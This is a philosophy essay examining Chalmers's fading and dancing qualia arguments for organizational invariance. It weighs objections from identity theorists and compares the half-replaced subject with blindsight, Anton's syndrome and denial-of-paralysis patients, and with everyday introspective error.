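A sorites argument uses many small steps to reach an absurd conclusion, such as that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. The case for Robot's experience would have the same fault if its premises were that Dave is conscious and that replacing one neuron in a conscious system always leaves it conscious.

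Chalmers does not assume that one replacement always preserves consciousness. He is willing to suppose that experience fades gradually to nothing, as the man's hair does. His objection is that the subjects in the middle would be so wrong about themselves. His case against sudden disappearance requires ruling out only a large abrupt change, from rich experience to none, such as a fall from 100 to 0 on the invented scale. As Mogensen points out, this seems to allow a single replacement to take someone from very faint experience to none, such as from 1 to 0.

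This answers the charge that the argument is a sorites, but it leaves open whether there is always a definite fact about who is conscious. That question became the basis of a separate objection.

### Perfect actors and lookup tables

Another objection is that the argument proves too much. If small steps lead from Dave to any system with his organization, perhaps they also lead to any system that merely behaves like him, such as Block's giant lookup table, which stores a suitable output for every pattern of inputs. Few people would call such a table conscious, so if the same reasoning shows that it is, the reasoning must be flawed.

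Chalmers has two replies. First, Joe poses a problem because he makes the same judgments as Dave, which we know because he shares Dave's organization. A system that shares only Dave's behavior may judge quite differently, as a perfect actor can complain of a headache without believing that he has one, so nobody in that series need be systematically wrong about anything. Second, it is unclear how to get from a brain to a lookup table by small steps without disturbing the behavior. If the steps are large, an abrupt loss of experience along the way is no longer so implausible.

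### Beyond silicon

The argument does not depend on silicon. Chalmers describes how Robot could be gradually turned into a system made of people. The silicon brain is first stretched over many square miles and slowed down enough for people to keep up. People then replace the chips one at a time, each responding to signals as the chip did. In the 1995 version, tiny homunculi replace the neurons and then begin to take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single homunculus does all the work. Chalmers concludes that even this last system would have experiences, but that the homunculus would not have them, since it only keeps the process going.

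That result may make some readers more suspicious of the argument. Someone who is certain that a clerk shuffling paper cannot produce a headache has a reason to think one of the premises is false. Chalmers would answer that it is just as hard to see how a mass of neurons could produce a headache, and yet it does. This is a fair reply to the intuition, but it does not make it any easier to believe that shuffling paper could produce a headache.

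In the book, Chalmers also suggests that experience does not require an exact copy of a human organization. If someone's organization changed gradually while they remained rational and kept most of their beliefs about their experience, then by similar reasoning they would very likely stay conscious. Without this argument, the principle of organizational invariance would be compatible with only one person's organization giving rise to experience.

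Even if all this is right, Robot might see blue where Dave sees red. The subjects between them would see intermediate colors, as vivid and as finely distinguished as Dave's, so none of them would be systematically wrong about their experiences. To rule this out, Chalmers adds the dancing qualia argument. He marks off the series at every tenth of the brain. Ten differences too small to notice cannot add up to the difference between red and blue, so two neighboring marks must differ noticeably in experience. He then imagines giving Dave the silicon circuit responsible for that difference as a backup to the matching neural circuit, with a switch between them. As someone flips the switch, the apple on Dave's desk turns from red to blue and back for him. His functional organization never changes, so he notices nothing, even if he is staring at the apple. The same switch could take an experience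 from vivid to tepid and back, so the argument also counts against absent qualia. Chalmers at first considered it stronger than the fading argument, because it is harder to believe that someone could miss such a sudden and striking change. According to Mogensen, he had reversed the ranking by 2010.

### What an opponent can still accept

Chalmers calls all this a plausibility argument. He doesn't think such questions can be settled by proof, since nobody can even disprove that only one being in the world is conscious. He compares his cases to Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which quantum mechanics appears to leave a cat both alive and dead until someone looks. Every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for the cat, and some do so better than others, though the thought experiment didn't settle which interpretation is right. In the same way, every theory of consciousness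 has to account for Joe's case.

In the later text, Chalmers imagines that partial replacement has become common. People would meet friends and relatives with silicon in their heads who behaved as they always had, and few would seriously think that these people's experience had faded. He is probably right about what people would believe, but this adds no evidence, because the friends would behave the same way whether or not their experience had faded. Chalmers similarly says that there would be no point in performing the dancing qualia experiment, because we already know that the subject would report no change.

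An opponent can therefore reject the conclusion, but Chalmers says that they must then "bite the bullet" and accept either that a rational, conscious person could be massively mistaken about their experience or that the laws of nature contain a brute jump. He thinks both are much less plausible than organizational invariance, "other things being equal". In the book, he concedes that biting the bullet, unlike the other objections he considers, is not obviously wrong.

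Other things may not be equal for an identity theorist. Someone who already has good reasons to think that pain is a neural process will weigh them against the strangeness of Joe's case, and may decide that his case is the smaller problem. How serious a problem it is depends on exactly what Joe gets wrong and whether real people ever make the same kind of mistake.

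## What the half-replaced subject believes, from 1992

Joe is wrong about his experience only if he still makes the judgments that Dave makes. Chalmers infers that he does because they share the same organization, but philosophers disagree about whether organization fixes what a person judges. If it doesn't, Joe might be right about his faded experience or have no opinion about it.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle suggested that someone undergoing the replacement might know their experience was shrinking. They would want to cry out that they were going blind, but would hear their own voice saying that they saw a red object.

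### No room for new beliefs

If Searle is right, Joe's statements about his experience are false, but he isn't mistaken about it because his beliefs are true. Chalmers replies that there is "simply no room in the system" for those beliefs.

1. A belief has to make some difference to how a system works, if not to its behavior then to some process inside it.
2. The trapped subject has mental states that Dave lacks, such as the belief that he can't see anything, a desire to cry out, and amazement.
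3. His remaining neurons are some of Dave's neurons, and they are doing what they did in Dave, where they helped to support the thought that this was a nice basketball game.
4. The chips are doing what the missing neurons did, and Searle would hardly want to say that the silicon is doing the extra believing.
5. So nothing in the subject could be the amazement.

The trapped subject would have to follow the doctors' questions, notice that his voice was giving the wrong answers, and try to interrupt it. All this requires activity that changes from moment to moment, but every neuron and chip in Joe is already being used for Dave's train of thought.

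One could say that neurons and silicon interact to produce the new beliefs without altering the organization, but Chalmers thinks this would be magic. One could also say that the beliefs belong to a mind independent of the brain, but an identity theorist is least able to accept that. Chalmers grants that a change of material might just conceivably turn a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it much harder to believe that such a change could turn someone's enjoyment of a game into the thought that they were stuck in a horror movie, because the rule connecting brains with thoughts would then be completely arbitrary.

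Searle also considered the possibility that the implants would slowly paralyze the patient. That may be what would happen, but a paralyzed patient no longer has Dave's organization.

### If beliefs are brain states too

The reply works against Searle's trapped subject. But it shows only that Joe gains no beliefs, and he might still lose some. Chalmers originally claimed that Joe misjudges his experience "on a functional construal of judgment", and not every identity theorist accepts that construal. Armstrong, and eventually Smart, thought beliefs were brain states too. On their view, Dave's belief that his head is throbbing is a neural state, B, just as his headache is the neural process N.

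As the chips take over, B dwindles along with N. Joe still says his head is throbbing, but halfway through the series he may only half believe it, and Robot believes nothing. Joe would then resemble someone whose whole mind is slipping away more than someone with a delusion, although nobody could tell this from talking to him.

This makes Joe's error smaller but doesn't remove it, because half believing that a pain is severe is not the same as believing that it is mild. The view also depends on the order in which the surgeon replaces the neurons. Suppose the surgeon starts with the neurons involved in feeling the headache and leaves the neurons for B until last. Partway through, B is still entirely biological and the subject believes as firmly as Dave does that his head is throbbing, but the headache has faded. He is plainly wrong, and Chalmers could use him instead of Joe in the argument.

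Replacing the neurons in the opposite order produces a subject who has a severe headache but no belief about it, and whose complaints happen to be accurate. This is strange, but the subject isn't mistaken. To rule out the mistaken subject, the identity theorist would have to hold that B and N share their neurons, so that a surgeon could not remove the headache and leave the belief intact. Some philosophers hold a similar view about a special class of beliefs.

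### Why Place treated belief differently

Place held that beliefs are dispositions to behave, a common view in the 1950s. On this view, believing that the ice is thin means being ready to keep off it, warn other people, and so on. Nothing in particular has to be happening inside the believer at the time. Place thought this approach failed only for an "intractable residue", such as pains, dreams and the way things look and sound, which seemed to require an inner process. He proposed the identity theory to explain what that process was, so he didn't need to extend it to belief. According to Closer To Truth's *Place's Empirical Identity and the Phenomenological Fallacy*, he kept the theory limited in this way in his later work.

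A disposition can survive a change of material. A door can close by itself whether it has a steel spring or a hanging weight. So by Place's standard, Joe keeps all of Dave's beliefs, as Chalmers's argument requires.

Place could have avoided this result by denying that Joe's complaint expresses a belief. Gilbert Ryle had treated first-person reports as "avowals", which are rather like sophisticated winces and so cannot be false. But Closer To Truth reports that Place found this implausible.

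Place did have an account of what such reports mean, much like Smart's, and it helps Joe a little. On this account, when Joe says that he sees bright red, he means that he is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at bright red things. This is false on the morning after the operation, because his normal experiences of those things were bright, but it may be true after twenty years, because by then he normally has pale experiences of them.

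Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, distinguishes the concept of the quality that red things typically cause in *me* from the concept of the quality they typically cause in people in my community. This account could involve either. Joe's report becomes true with time only if it uses the first concept; if it uses the second, it stays false as long as most of the people around him still have neurons.

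### Concepts that contain the experience

We can also think about an experience without referring to red things or green patches. Sundström (2011), in *Phenomenal concepts*, gives the example of attending to how a current pain feels and thinking about that feeling as such. Philosophers call the concepts we use in such thoughts phenomenal concepts, and some believe the experience itself is part of the concept.

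*Acquaintance and the Mind-Body Problem* (Balog 2012) explains this by analogy with quotation. To refer to the word "dog", we put the word itself between quotation marks. If we put a live cat between quotation marks, people would understand that we meant cats. Balog suggests that when we attend to a current experience, some mental operation similarly makes the experience itself part of a thought. If someone forms such a concept, R, and judges "I have R", the judgment cannot be false, because they could not have formed R without having the experience.

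This suits an identity theorist, because Balog thinks the neural state that makes up the concept is also the state it refers to. It also rules out what she calls a "partial conceptual zombie", someone who has our concept of current pain but is not in pain, so a surgeon could not remove the pain without changing this belief.

Chalmers defends a similar view without assuming that experiences are physical. He pictures the concept as having a slot that the current quality fills, so a change in the quality changes what the person is thinking. He calls the resulting judgments direct phenomenal beliefs and concludes that "a direct phenomenal belief cannot be false".

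It follows that functional isomorphs need not share all their judgments. If tomatoes look red to one and green to the other, the slot contains a different quality in each, so they believe different things even though they say the same words. Shoemaker had already conceded in 1975 that no causal role could define a belief about one specific quality. Dave's slot contains bright red, Joe's contains something paler, and Robot's is empty. Chalmers thinks a concept with an empty slot probably has no content, in which case Robot's judgment is false or isn't about anything. So by Chalmers's own later account, some of Joe's judgments differ from Dave's and are true.

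This weakens the step from shared organization to shared judgments, but a post on the blog Vacchablogga offers a repair in a footnote. It is enough for the argument against fading if function determines judgments about whether one's experience has *changed*, even if it doesn't determine every judgment about experience.

In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau gives up his earlier account, which resembled Balog's. He now starts from how we think about things we have seen. Someone who sees an unfamiliar bird stores a sensory pattern, or template, which becomes active again when they see or imagine the bird. They use it to collect information about the bird, such as whether it has a pleasant song. They can also think about the *experience* of seeing the bird by using the same template to collect information about that experience, for example that it stops when they close their eyes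 and goes fuzzy when they are tired.

Thinking about an experience in this way still involves having it or imagining it. But Papineau holds that the thought refers to the experience because of the job the template does, and he accepts that a state with a different feel, or none, could do the same job and refer to the same thing. He also holds that a template normally refers to whatever first gave rise to it. Joe's template for red dates from when he was Dave, so when he thinks "this experience", he may be referring to the bright kind even though his current experience is pale. Papineau allows that a template's reference can shift if something new keeps triggering it and information about the new thing displaces the old. Joe's thought might eventually refer to the pale kind and so become true.

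### Three of Joe's judgments

Suppose Dave has the operation overnight and goes to another game the next day as Joe. On the invented scale, red had a vividness of 100 yesterday and has 50 today. He looks at the same uniforms and makes three judgments.

| Account of belief | "I am having this experience" | "I see bright red" | "This is as vivid as yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disposition to behave | True | False at first | False |
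| A brain state, with its neurons half replaced | Half believed | Half believed | Half believed |
| A brain state, with its neurons untouched | True | False | False |
| A concept containing the experience, where one applies | True | Probably false | False |
| A template that refers by its job | False at first | False at first | False |

On most of these accounts, "I am having this experience" is true, but if "this" only points at whatever Joe is experiencing, it is as trivially true as "I am here." Chalmers holds that a direct phenomenal belief is more substantial, because it specifies the quality of the experience and so rules out every other. In that sense, Joe knows exactly what his pale red is like.

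Joe goes wrong when he classifies his experience. To judge that he sees bright red, he has to apply a concept he already had, and Chalmers says that such judgments can be wrong. Chalmers gives the example of a person who expects to be burned and momentarily takes a cold sensation for a hot one. He thinks this person may have a correct direct belief about the coldness while classifying the sensation as hot. Joe similarly has a correct concept of his present experience and a concept of bright red from before the operation, and he wrongly takes them to be concepts of the same quality.

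Dave takes this step too, but for him the two concepts match. Chalmers holds that when they match, a person is justified in identifying them without further evidence. Joe goes through the same process as Dave, but his concepts do not match, so he lacks that justification. If Chalmers is right, two people with the same organization can differ in how well justified their judgments are, which makes it less clear that Joe is as reasonable as Dave just because they share the same organization.

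In Joe's thoughts, "bright red" may already mean something paler, which would make his judgment true. Chalmers tentatively suggests that when someone thinks about what red looks like without looking at anything red, what they are thinking of depends on faint mental images and on which experiences they would recognize as the same. Joe's images have presumably faded too, and he would "recognize" the pale quality every time. This possibility is why the table has "probably false".

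No such change of meaning can make "This is as vivid as yesterday" true, because Joe is applying the same standard to both days. The claim is still false if his memory of yesterday has faded too, because it is about how vivid his experience was yesterday, not how vivid his memory of it is now. If he fully believes what he says, he is wrong on every account in the table.

The size of this error depends on how quickly the surgeon works. Spread evenly over a thousand days, the operation reduces vividness by only 0.05 points a day, which nobody could be expected to notice from one day to the next. Joe would be badly wrong only when comparing his experience with what it was years ago, and people are bad at such comparisons anyway. Chalmers cites evidence that it is difficult to reidentify an exact quality after some time has passed. Someone who had been half silicon since birth could correctly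 say that red was as vivid as it had ever been. But with Chalmers's switch between neural and silicon circuits, the whole error could arise in an instant.

Slow surgery also doesn't help with comparisons that Joe makes at a single moment. If he attends to each of the sixteen scarves in turn, he can form sixteen true direct beliefs about how they look. He will still judge that no two of them look alike, although some do. Chalmers allows for errors of this general kind. He describes someone who attends to two different qualities, has a correct concept of each, and mistakenly takes them to be the same. Joe makes the reverse mistake, and keeps making it while looking straight at the scarves.

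If some concepts contain the experience, Joe is not wrong about everything he experiences. But Chalmers thinks that people form direct beliefs only rarely, when they stop to attend to an experience. Most of what we think about our experience is like "I am in pain", which applies a concept we already have. Joe's true beliefs are therefore a small minority. They also don't help him correct the others. To get from "I have R" to "my headache is mild", he would have to classify R correctly, and he classifies it as a severe throb every time.

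## Blindsight and denied deficits as precedents

Joe's mistake would be more plausible if doctors had already seen patients make it. We can compare him with real patients by sorting people according to how strong their experience is and how strong they judge it to be.

| | Judged strong | Judged weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong experience** | Dave, who has a severe throb and judges it severe | Someone who has a severe throb and judges it a twinge |
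| **Weak experience** | Joe, who has a twinge and judges it a severe throb | Someone who has a twinge and judges it a twinge |

Dave and the person in the bottom right corner judge correctly. Joe overstates his experience, and the person in the top right corner understates theirs. Having no experience counts here as the extreme case of a weak one. A precedent for Joe would be a patient who overstates an experience. The patient must also be conscious and rational, because Chalmers's principle covers only such subjects.

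### Good guesses about a blind field

Most visual information reaches the rest of the cortex through the primary visual cortex, or V1. People who lose V1 on one side usually report being blind in the opposite half of the visual field. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric and colleagues, 2022) recounts early hints that some vision survives. War veterans with this kind of blindness could sometimes detect movement in the blind half, and a monkey without V1 learned through daily training to guide much of its behavior by sight.

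In 1974 the psychologist Larry Weiskrantz and his colleagues published tests of D.B., who had damage to his right V1 and said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes how they flashed a light in the blind area and asked D.B. to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. When he reached for it with a finger instead, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He also guessed well above chance whether a figure was an X or an O and whether a line was horizontal or vertical.

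D.B. was not recognizing shapes, however. Phillips (2021), in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, reports that when Weiskrantz later gave D.B. figures whose parts had the same orientations, such as triangles with straight or curved sides, he guessed no better than chance. Metal clips in D.B.'s brain prevented anyone from mapping the damage properly. He also seems to have recovered some sight in later years.

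Much of the later research relies on another man, G.Y., who lost nearly all of his left V1 in a traffic accident at the age of eight. In 1997 Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz flashed a black disc in his blind field during one of two short intervals and asked him which interval it was. At two of the locations they tested, he was right on 98 and 97 percent of trials (chance was 50 percent) but reported awareness on only 65 and 62 percent. Even if all his errors fell on trials without reported awareness, he was right on over 90 percent of those trials.

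Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight. On the standard reading, patients like G.Y. can use visual information to answer questions without any visual experience of it.

### One weak signal and a cautious answer

Phillips thinks blindsight patients do have visual experiences, but don't report them because they are so poor and so unlike ordinary sight. He argues from signal detection theory, in which a person's answer depends on both a noisy sensory signal and how strong they decide the signal must be before they say "yes".

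The signal varies from trial to trial, even when there is nothing to see. Sensitivity (d′) is how many standard deviations separate the average signal with a stimulus from the average signal without one. The person's criterion (c) is how far above the midpoint between those two averages the signal must be for them to say "yes". If they only have to choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus, they can pick the one with the stronger signal, and c makes no difference.

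In 1998 Azzopardi and Cowey measured G.Y.'s criterion for yes-or-no questions at 1.867, which is very cautious. We can suppose his sensitivity was 1. They calculated that, at about this level, caution could explain a large gap between the two kinds of test. Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

- When there is a stimulus, he says "yes" on 1 − Φ(1.367), or about 9 percent, of trials.
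- When there is none, he says "yes" on 1 − Φ(2.367), or about 1 percent.
- When he has to choose between two intervals, he is right on Φ(1/√2), or about 76 percent.

With a single weak signal, he would therefore deny seeing the stimulus on nine out of ten trials and still choose correctly on three out of four. The calculation removes one reason to think that a separate, unconscious signal must be behind his good guesses, though it doesn't settle whether the single signal is conscious.

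If caution explains the denials, patients should acknowledge more experience when experimenters ask differently, and some do. In 2001, Stoerig and Barth found that G.Y. almost never pressed a button for lights in his blind field when told to press it if he *saw* something, but responded across large parts of that field when told to press it if he was *aware* of something. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008), in *Seeing without Seeing?*, found the usual signs of blindsight in a woman called G.R. But when they let her rate her experience on a four-point scale, from none to clear, her above-chance performance seemed to go with at least vague experience. Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, tested another woman, S.L., who had lost all of her left V1. According to Phillips, some of what she called guesses on a two-point scale turned out to be weak experiences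 on a four-point scale, and when she reported no experience at all, she did no better than chance.

G.Y.'s own descriptions also suggest that he had some awareness of the stimuli. He compared a moving stimulus to "a black shadow moving on a black background" and, on another occasion, to a mouse under a blanket. During a test with faint stimuli, he said his awareness score should be minus one or minus two. As Phillips points out, complete unawareness has no degrees, so some of what G.Y. called unawareness was probably very dim awareness.

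### The case for unconscious vision

Michel and Lau (2021), in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli but doubt that this awareness explains their good guesses. They note that S.L. performed at chance in four of her five tasks yet reported awareness on more than half the trials. Someone might sense that something has appeared, perhaps from their own eye movements, without experiencing its color or direction, and this awareness could not help them say what color it was.

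Their main evidence comes from a 2011 experiment by Persaud and colleagues, who showed G.Y. weaker stimuli on his good side so that he could tell them apart equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43 percent of trials on the good side and 3 percent on the blind side. Tiredness or general caution would have affected both sides. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers on both sides, but on the blind side his bets were a poorer guide to which answers were right.

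Phillips had responded to this sort of evidence by arguing that equal performance need not come from similar experiences. A color-blind driver can tell that a traffic light is red from its position, and a patient who can't see shapes can tell from the color. G.Y.'s experiences on the blind side might be so strange that he hesitates to call them "seeing" and sets a stricter criterion there. Michel and Lau find this ad hoc unless Phillips can identify some further difference that the strangeness makes. They also ask why years of practice didn't teach G.Y. to use these experiences better, since people can learn to use very unusual ones.

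For stationary stimuli, G.Y. did worse on yes-or-no questions than his success at choosing which interval contained the stimulus would predict, even after allowing for his caution in saying yes. For moving stimuli, his results on the two tests agreed. Azzopardi and Cowey suggested that his criterion for saying yes varied from trial to trial when the stimuli were stationary, which would make him look less sensitive than he was. Phillips attributes this variation to a lack of practice, since G.Y. relies on the intact side of his visual field in everyday life. Michel and Lau suggest instead that his criterion varied because he had no conscious experience of stationary stimuli to keep it steady.

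They also question whether a criterion has to reflect how someone chooses to answer. Neurons that respond to elephants presumably fire now and then when there is no elephant, but people don't see a faint elephant every time this happens. So perception itself may have a threshold below which brain activity produces no experience. If G.Y.'s threshold is very high, the arithmetic above still holds, but he is right when he says he saw nothing.

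Derrien and colleagues describe patients who correctly report feeling that something is present in the blind field but perform at chance when they have to detect or identify it. They call this "blindsense" and say that half the patients in one group had it, though they acknowledge that the concept is still disputed. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, discusses the practice of matching performance. If being conscious of something just is having a strong signal, then holding the signal fixed is like asking whether height helps in basketball while comparing only people with equally long bones. Michel and Lau answer that blindsight shows signal strength and consciousness are separable, which Schwitzgebel considers too simple. *Better methods won't achieve consensus*, a comment on Phillips's website, argues that better measurements can't settle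 the matter until researchers agree on how sensitivity and caution relate to consciousness. That seems right about the evidence so far, because a high threshold for answering and a high threshold for experiencing can produce the same answers.

### Which way the error runs

We don't need to settle this to compare the patients with Joe. On the standard reading, G.Y. has no experience of the disc and reports none. He belongs in the bottom right corner of the table, with the people who judge a weak experience to be weak. On Phillips's reading, G.Y. has a dim experience and reports none, so he understates it, though he may not be misjudging it. Phillips remarks that if "things" means objects, G.Y. is right to deny seeing things, since he seems to experience no objects on that side.

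The patients do pass the other two tests, since they are conscious and their denials don't seem irrational. G.Y. reads the scientific papers about himself and has appeared in documentaries.

The standard reading still gives an identity theorist some support. Joe can put the sixteen scarves in order although some of them look alike to him. If G.Y. can tell stimuli apart with no experience at all, that part of Joe's story is plausible. But G.Y. does not claim that he experienced the difference. When he lost the experience, his judgments about it changed too, even though he kept some visual abilities. If anything, this slightly favors Chalmers, who thinks that rational people can tell what they are experiencing. The support is slight because losing V1 changed G.Y.'s functional organization, so his judgments could change, unlike Joe's.

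A rarer disorder presents the same choice. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, describes a patient whom Hartmann and colleagues studied. The man thought he was blind and could not tell whether the lights in a room were on. Yet a small surviving part of V1 let him read single words and recognize faces when they appeared in the upper right of his visual field. When asked how he knew what a word was, he said "it clicks", and he denied seeing it. Block suggests that he may have had access to visual information without any visual experience, in which case his denial was correct. If he did experience the words, he understated his experience, whereas Joe overstates his.

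### Blind people who say they can see

Anton's syndrome, which has the opposite pattern, is much closer to Joe's case. Patients who have gone blind, usually through strokes that damage the visual cortex on both sides, insist that they can see. They also confabulate, sincerely making up details such as descriptions of the room. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied that anything was wrong with her sight and described surroundings she could not see. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man whose pupils still reacted to light but who could recognize objects only by touch. After surgery to remove part of a blood clot from his brain, he said that he could see, but he did not blink when something threatened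 his eyes, and he described the objects in front of him wrongly.

These patients are plainly conscious, since they hear and answer questions, and just as plainly wrong about the room. It is harder to say whether they are wrong about their experience, because there are at least three possibilities.

- The patient has no visual experience and judges that they have plenty. This resembles the version of Joe in which the surgeon replaces the visual neurons first, so that he sees nothing but goes on praising the uniforms.
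- The patient has faint mental images and takes them for ordinary sight. This would be Joe's error almost exactly, a weak experience that someone judges to be a strong one.
- The patient has vivid hallucinations. They are then right that they are having rich visual experiences and wrong only about what is in front of them, like someone who misjudges the color of a shirt but not how it looks.

Chalmers grants that people who deny their blindness likely have no visual experience, so he doesn't rely on the claim that they hallucinate. But a doctor who watches a patient walk into a door learns that the patient can't see the door, and much less about what the patient is experiencing. Errors about one's own experience are therefore hard to detect even in the clinical cases. McKilliam notes in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* that many people think such errors are difficult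 or even impossible to detect.

Even if some patients make Joe's mistake, the rest of us need not conclude that we might be making it too. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, considers both Anton's syndrome and zombies, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no experience. Disjunctivists about perception hold that seeing an apple and hallucinating one are different kinds of state, even if the person can't tell which they are in. Macpherson proposes that, similarly, attending to an experience you are having is a different kind of state from merely seeming to attend to one. An identity theorist could use this to argue that Dave knows about his headache even though a patient with Anton's syndrome could be just as confident. It is less clear where Joe would fit, since he attends to a real experience but misjudges its strength.

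### Paralyzed arms that patients say are moving

Anton's syndrome is one form of anosognosia, the neurologist Joseph Babinski's term for the failure to recognize one's own deficit. Another form affects people with hemiplegia, or paralysis of one side of the body. In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) uses this second form as his main precedent for Joe, drawing on work by Marcel (2004) and Fotopoulou and colleagues (2010).

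A doctor asks the patient to raise the paralyzed arm. The patient can see that the arm stays still but says that it is moving. They may complain accurately about their other problems. Block thinks that such a patient may be experiencing the arm as still while claiming that it moves. If the patient were hallucinating movement, the claim would fit the experience. Block accepts that hallucination may explain some denials of other deficits, but, following Fotopoulou and colleagues, he thinks it probably doesn't explain this one.

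If he is right, the patient judges that an experience of movement is present when it is absent, and so overestimates experience as Joe does. The evidence is indirect, however, because "My arm is moving" is a claim about the arm, not about the patient's experience. Block has watched many videos of these patients but admits that he has never seen anyone ask them, while they try to move, whether they are having the *experience* of moving. A patient might answer that it feels as if the arm is moving, or might admit that it feels still and insist that it is moving anyway. Only the first answer could be a false phenomenal judgment, and only if the patient felt no movement.

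*Anosognosia, Schizophrenia, and Multiplicity* treats anosognosia as a failure to notice that one's own experience has changed in basic ways. That would give an identity theorist exactly the precedent they need. But the description already includes an uncertain inference, from patients' failure to notice a problem with an arm to a failure to notice a change in their experience.

The cases also differ in scale, since the patient is wrong about one limb and Joe is wrong about the colors, the noise and the headache all at once. An identity theorist could reply that if one kind of judgment can stop matching experience, there is no obvious reason why several could not, provided that something interferes with all of them.

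### Whether these patients are rational

| Case | Conscious? | Rational? | Wrong in Joe's direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindsight, standard reading | Yes | Yes | No, the report is correct |
| Blindsight, Phillips's reading | Yes | Yes | No, the report is too modest |
| Patient who thinks he is blind but reads words | Yes | Apparently | No, correct or too modest |
| Anton's syndrome, no visual experience or faint images | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
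| Anton's syndrome, vivid hallucinations | Yes | Doubtful | No, right about the experience |
| Denial of paralysis | Yes | In some respects | Probably |

The patients who seem most rational do not overstate their experience. Others may overstate it, but they do not seem fully rational, as Chalmers pointed out in his 1995 article. He says that when illness has damaged how someone forms beliefs, "anything goes", and they might as well believe that they are Napoleon or that the moon is pink. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions from his beliefs and does not confabulate. Chalmers's principle therefore applies to Joe but not to patients who deny their blindness.

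Block accepts that patients who deny their paralysis are irrational in one respect, because they try to walk and fall over. But he thinks someone could make the same mistake without being irrational. He takes rationality to be mainly a matter of reasoning, evaluating, thinking and deciding, all of which might work well in someone whose experiences don't have their normal effects on their beliefs about those experiences.

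It does depend on the main thesis of his book, that perception and thought represent the world in different ways. He argues that perception is more like a picture and doesn't need concepts, whereas thought is built from concepts. If he is right, it at least makes sense that the connection between them could fail without harming either. Similarly, an accountant can do every sum correctly and still produce false accounts if a branch office sends in the wrong figures.

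But a competent accountant will question accounts that show a full warehouse if customers keep complaining that nothing has arrived. The woman who kept walking into things had similar evidence that something was wrong and ignored it. The man who says his arm is moving could check by looking at it. Whatever first produced these false beliefs, keeping them seems to require bad reasoning. *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* mentions that patients may make excuses for their failures or even endanger themselves to prove that they can see.

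Nobody complains to Joe, he never walks into anything, he sorts the scarves correctly, and everything he remembers and does fits his belief that he sees bright red. He can therefore keep this false belief without ever reasoning badly. This considerably strengthens Block's answer, because it explains why real patients who overstate their experience would tend to be irrational even if the irrationality did not cause the error. It also makes Joe's reasonableness in conversation weak evidence that he judges his experience correctly, since he would be equally reasonable either way.

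The precedents are weaker than an identity theorist would like, because illness has changed how these patients' brains function. Maddula and colleagues observe that the damage in Anton's syndrome extends beyond the visual cortex to other cortical centers. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* says that nobody knows why patients deny their blindness, but that damage to connections in the parietal lobe is a likely cause. If such damage can separate judgment from experience, it does so by changing the brain's functional organization, which Chalmers can accept.

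*Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome* describes a man who could perceive only light after strokes on both sides of his brain at about age 52. He did not deny that his sight was bad. Five years later he had another stroke and developed Anton's syndrome, the denial of blindness. A single patient can't establish much, and his sight may have differed on the two occasions. Still, his history suggests that losing visual experience is not enough to make someone overlook the loss, and that some further damage is necessary. A neurologist who examined Joe would find no such damage, so an identity theorist has to hold that replacing neurons with silicon can by itself separate his judgments from his experience.

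## Inattention and everyday mistakes about experience

An identity theorist would like to find Joe's mistake in healthy people, where a stroke could not explain it. In a 2010 reply to Chalmers, Eric Schwitzgebel gave an example from people's reports of how much they experience at any one moment. Some describe a wide visual field full of precise detail, along with sounds and the feeling of their clothes. Others say they experience only one or a few things at a time. On this sparse view, someone absorbed in a film does not feel their feet in their shoes.

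1. Healthy people disagree about whether ordinary experience is rich or sparse.
2. They are not just using words differently.
3. Their experiences do not differ nearly as much as their descriptions do.
4. So at least one group is badly wrong about its own experience.
5. It is therefore not absurd that a rational person could be badly wrong about how rich their experience is.
6. Joe makes a mistake of this kind, so his mistake is not absurd either.

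*Do You Have Constant Tactile Experience of Your Feet in Your Shoes?* (2006), an earlier paper by Schwitzgebel, defended step 2 with the example of an absent-minded driver. A man drives a route to work that he has driven a thousand times, brooding over a quarrel all the way. He stops at the red lights and stays in his lane, but when he arrives he remembers almost nothing of the road. Either he had visual experience during the drive or his eyes guided his driving without it. People who agree on what "experience" means can still disagree about which is true.

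Step 3 is harder to support. William James thought we feel every part of our body at every moment, whereas the psychologist Julian Jaynes said he was rarely conscious even of where he was when deep in thought. Perhaps each was right about himself. Schwitzgebel finds this idea appealing but assumes it is false.

Either the people who call experience rich are overestimating it, as Joe does, or the people who call it sparse are underestimating it. Chalmers's principle about rational subjects rules out both errors, so Schwitzgebel can challenge the principle without knowing which group is right.

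### Checking the refrigerator light

Schwitzgebel uses the example of a refrigerator light to explain how people could overestimate how rich their experience is. A child who opens the refrigerator always finds the light on and may conclude that it never goes off. Similarly, someone who wonders whether they feel their shoes immediately starts to feel them, and may conclude that they felt them all along.

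But the child is right about the light every time the door is open. Someone who thinks about their feet and judges "I feel my shoes" is also right, and goes wrong only in generalizing to times when they weren't checking. Joe is wrong even while he is checking. A closer match to Joe would be someone who looks at one word on a page and judges that their whole visual field is full of detail *now*. If experience is sparse, this judgment about their current experience is false, because it covers areas they aren't attending to at that moment.

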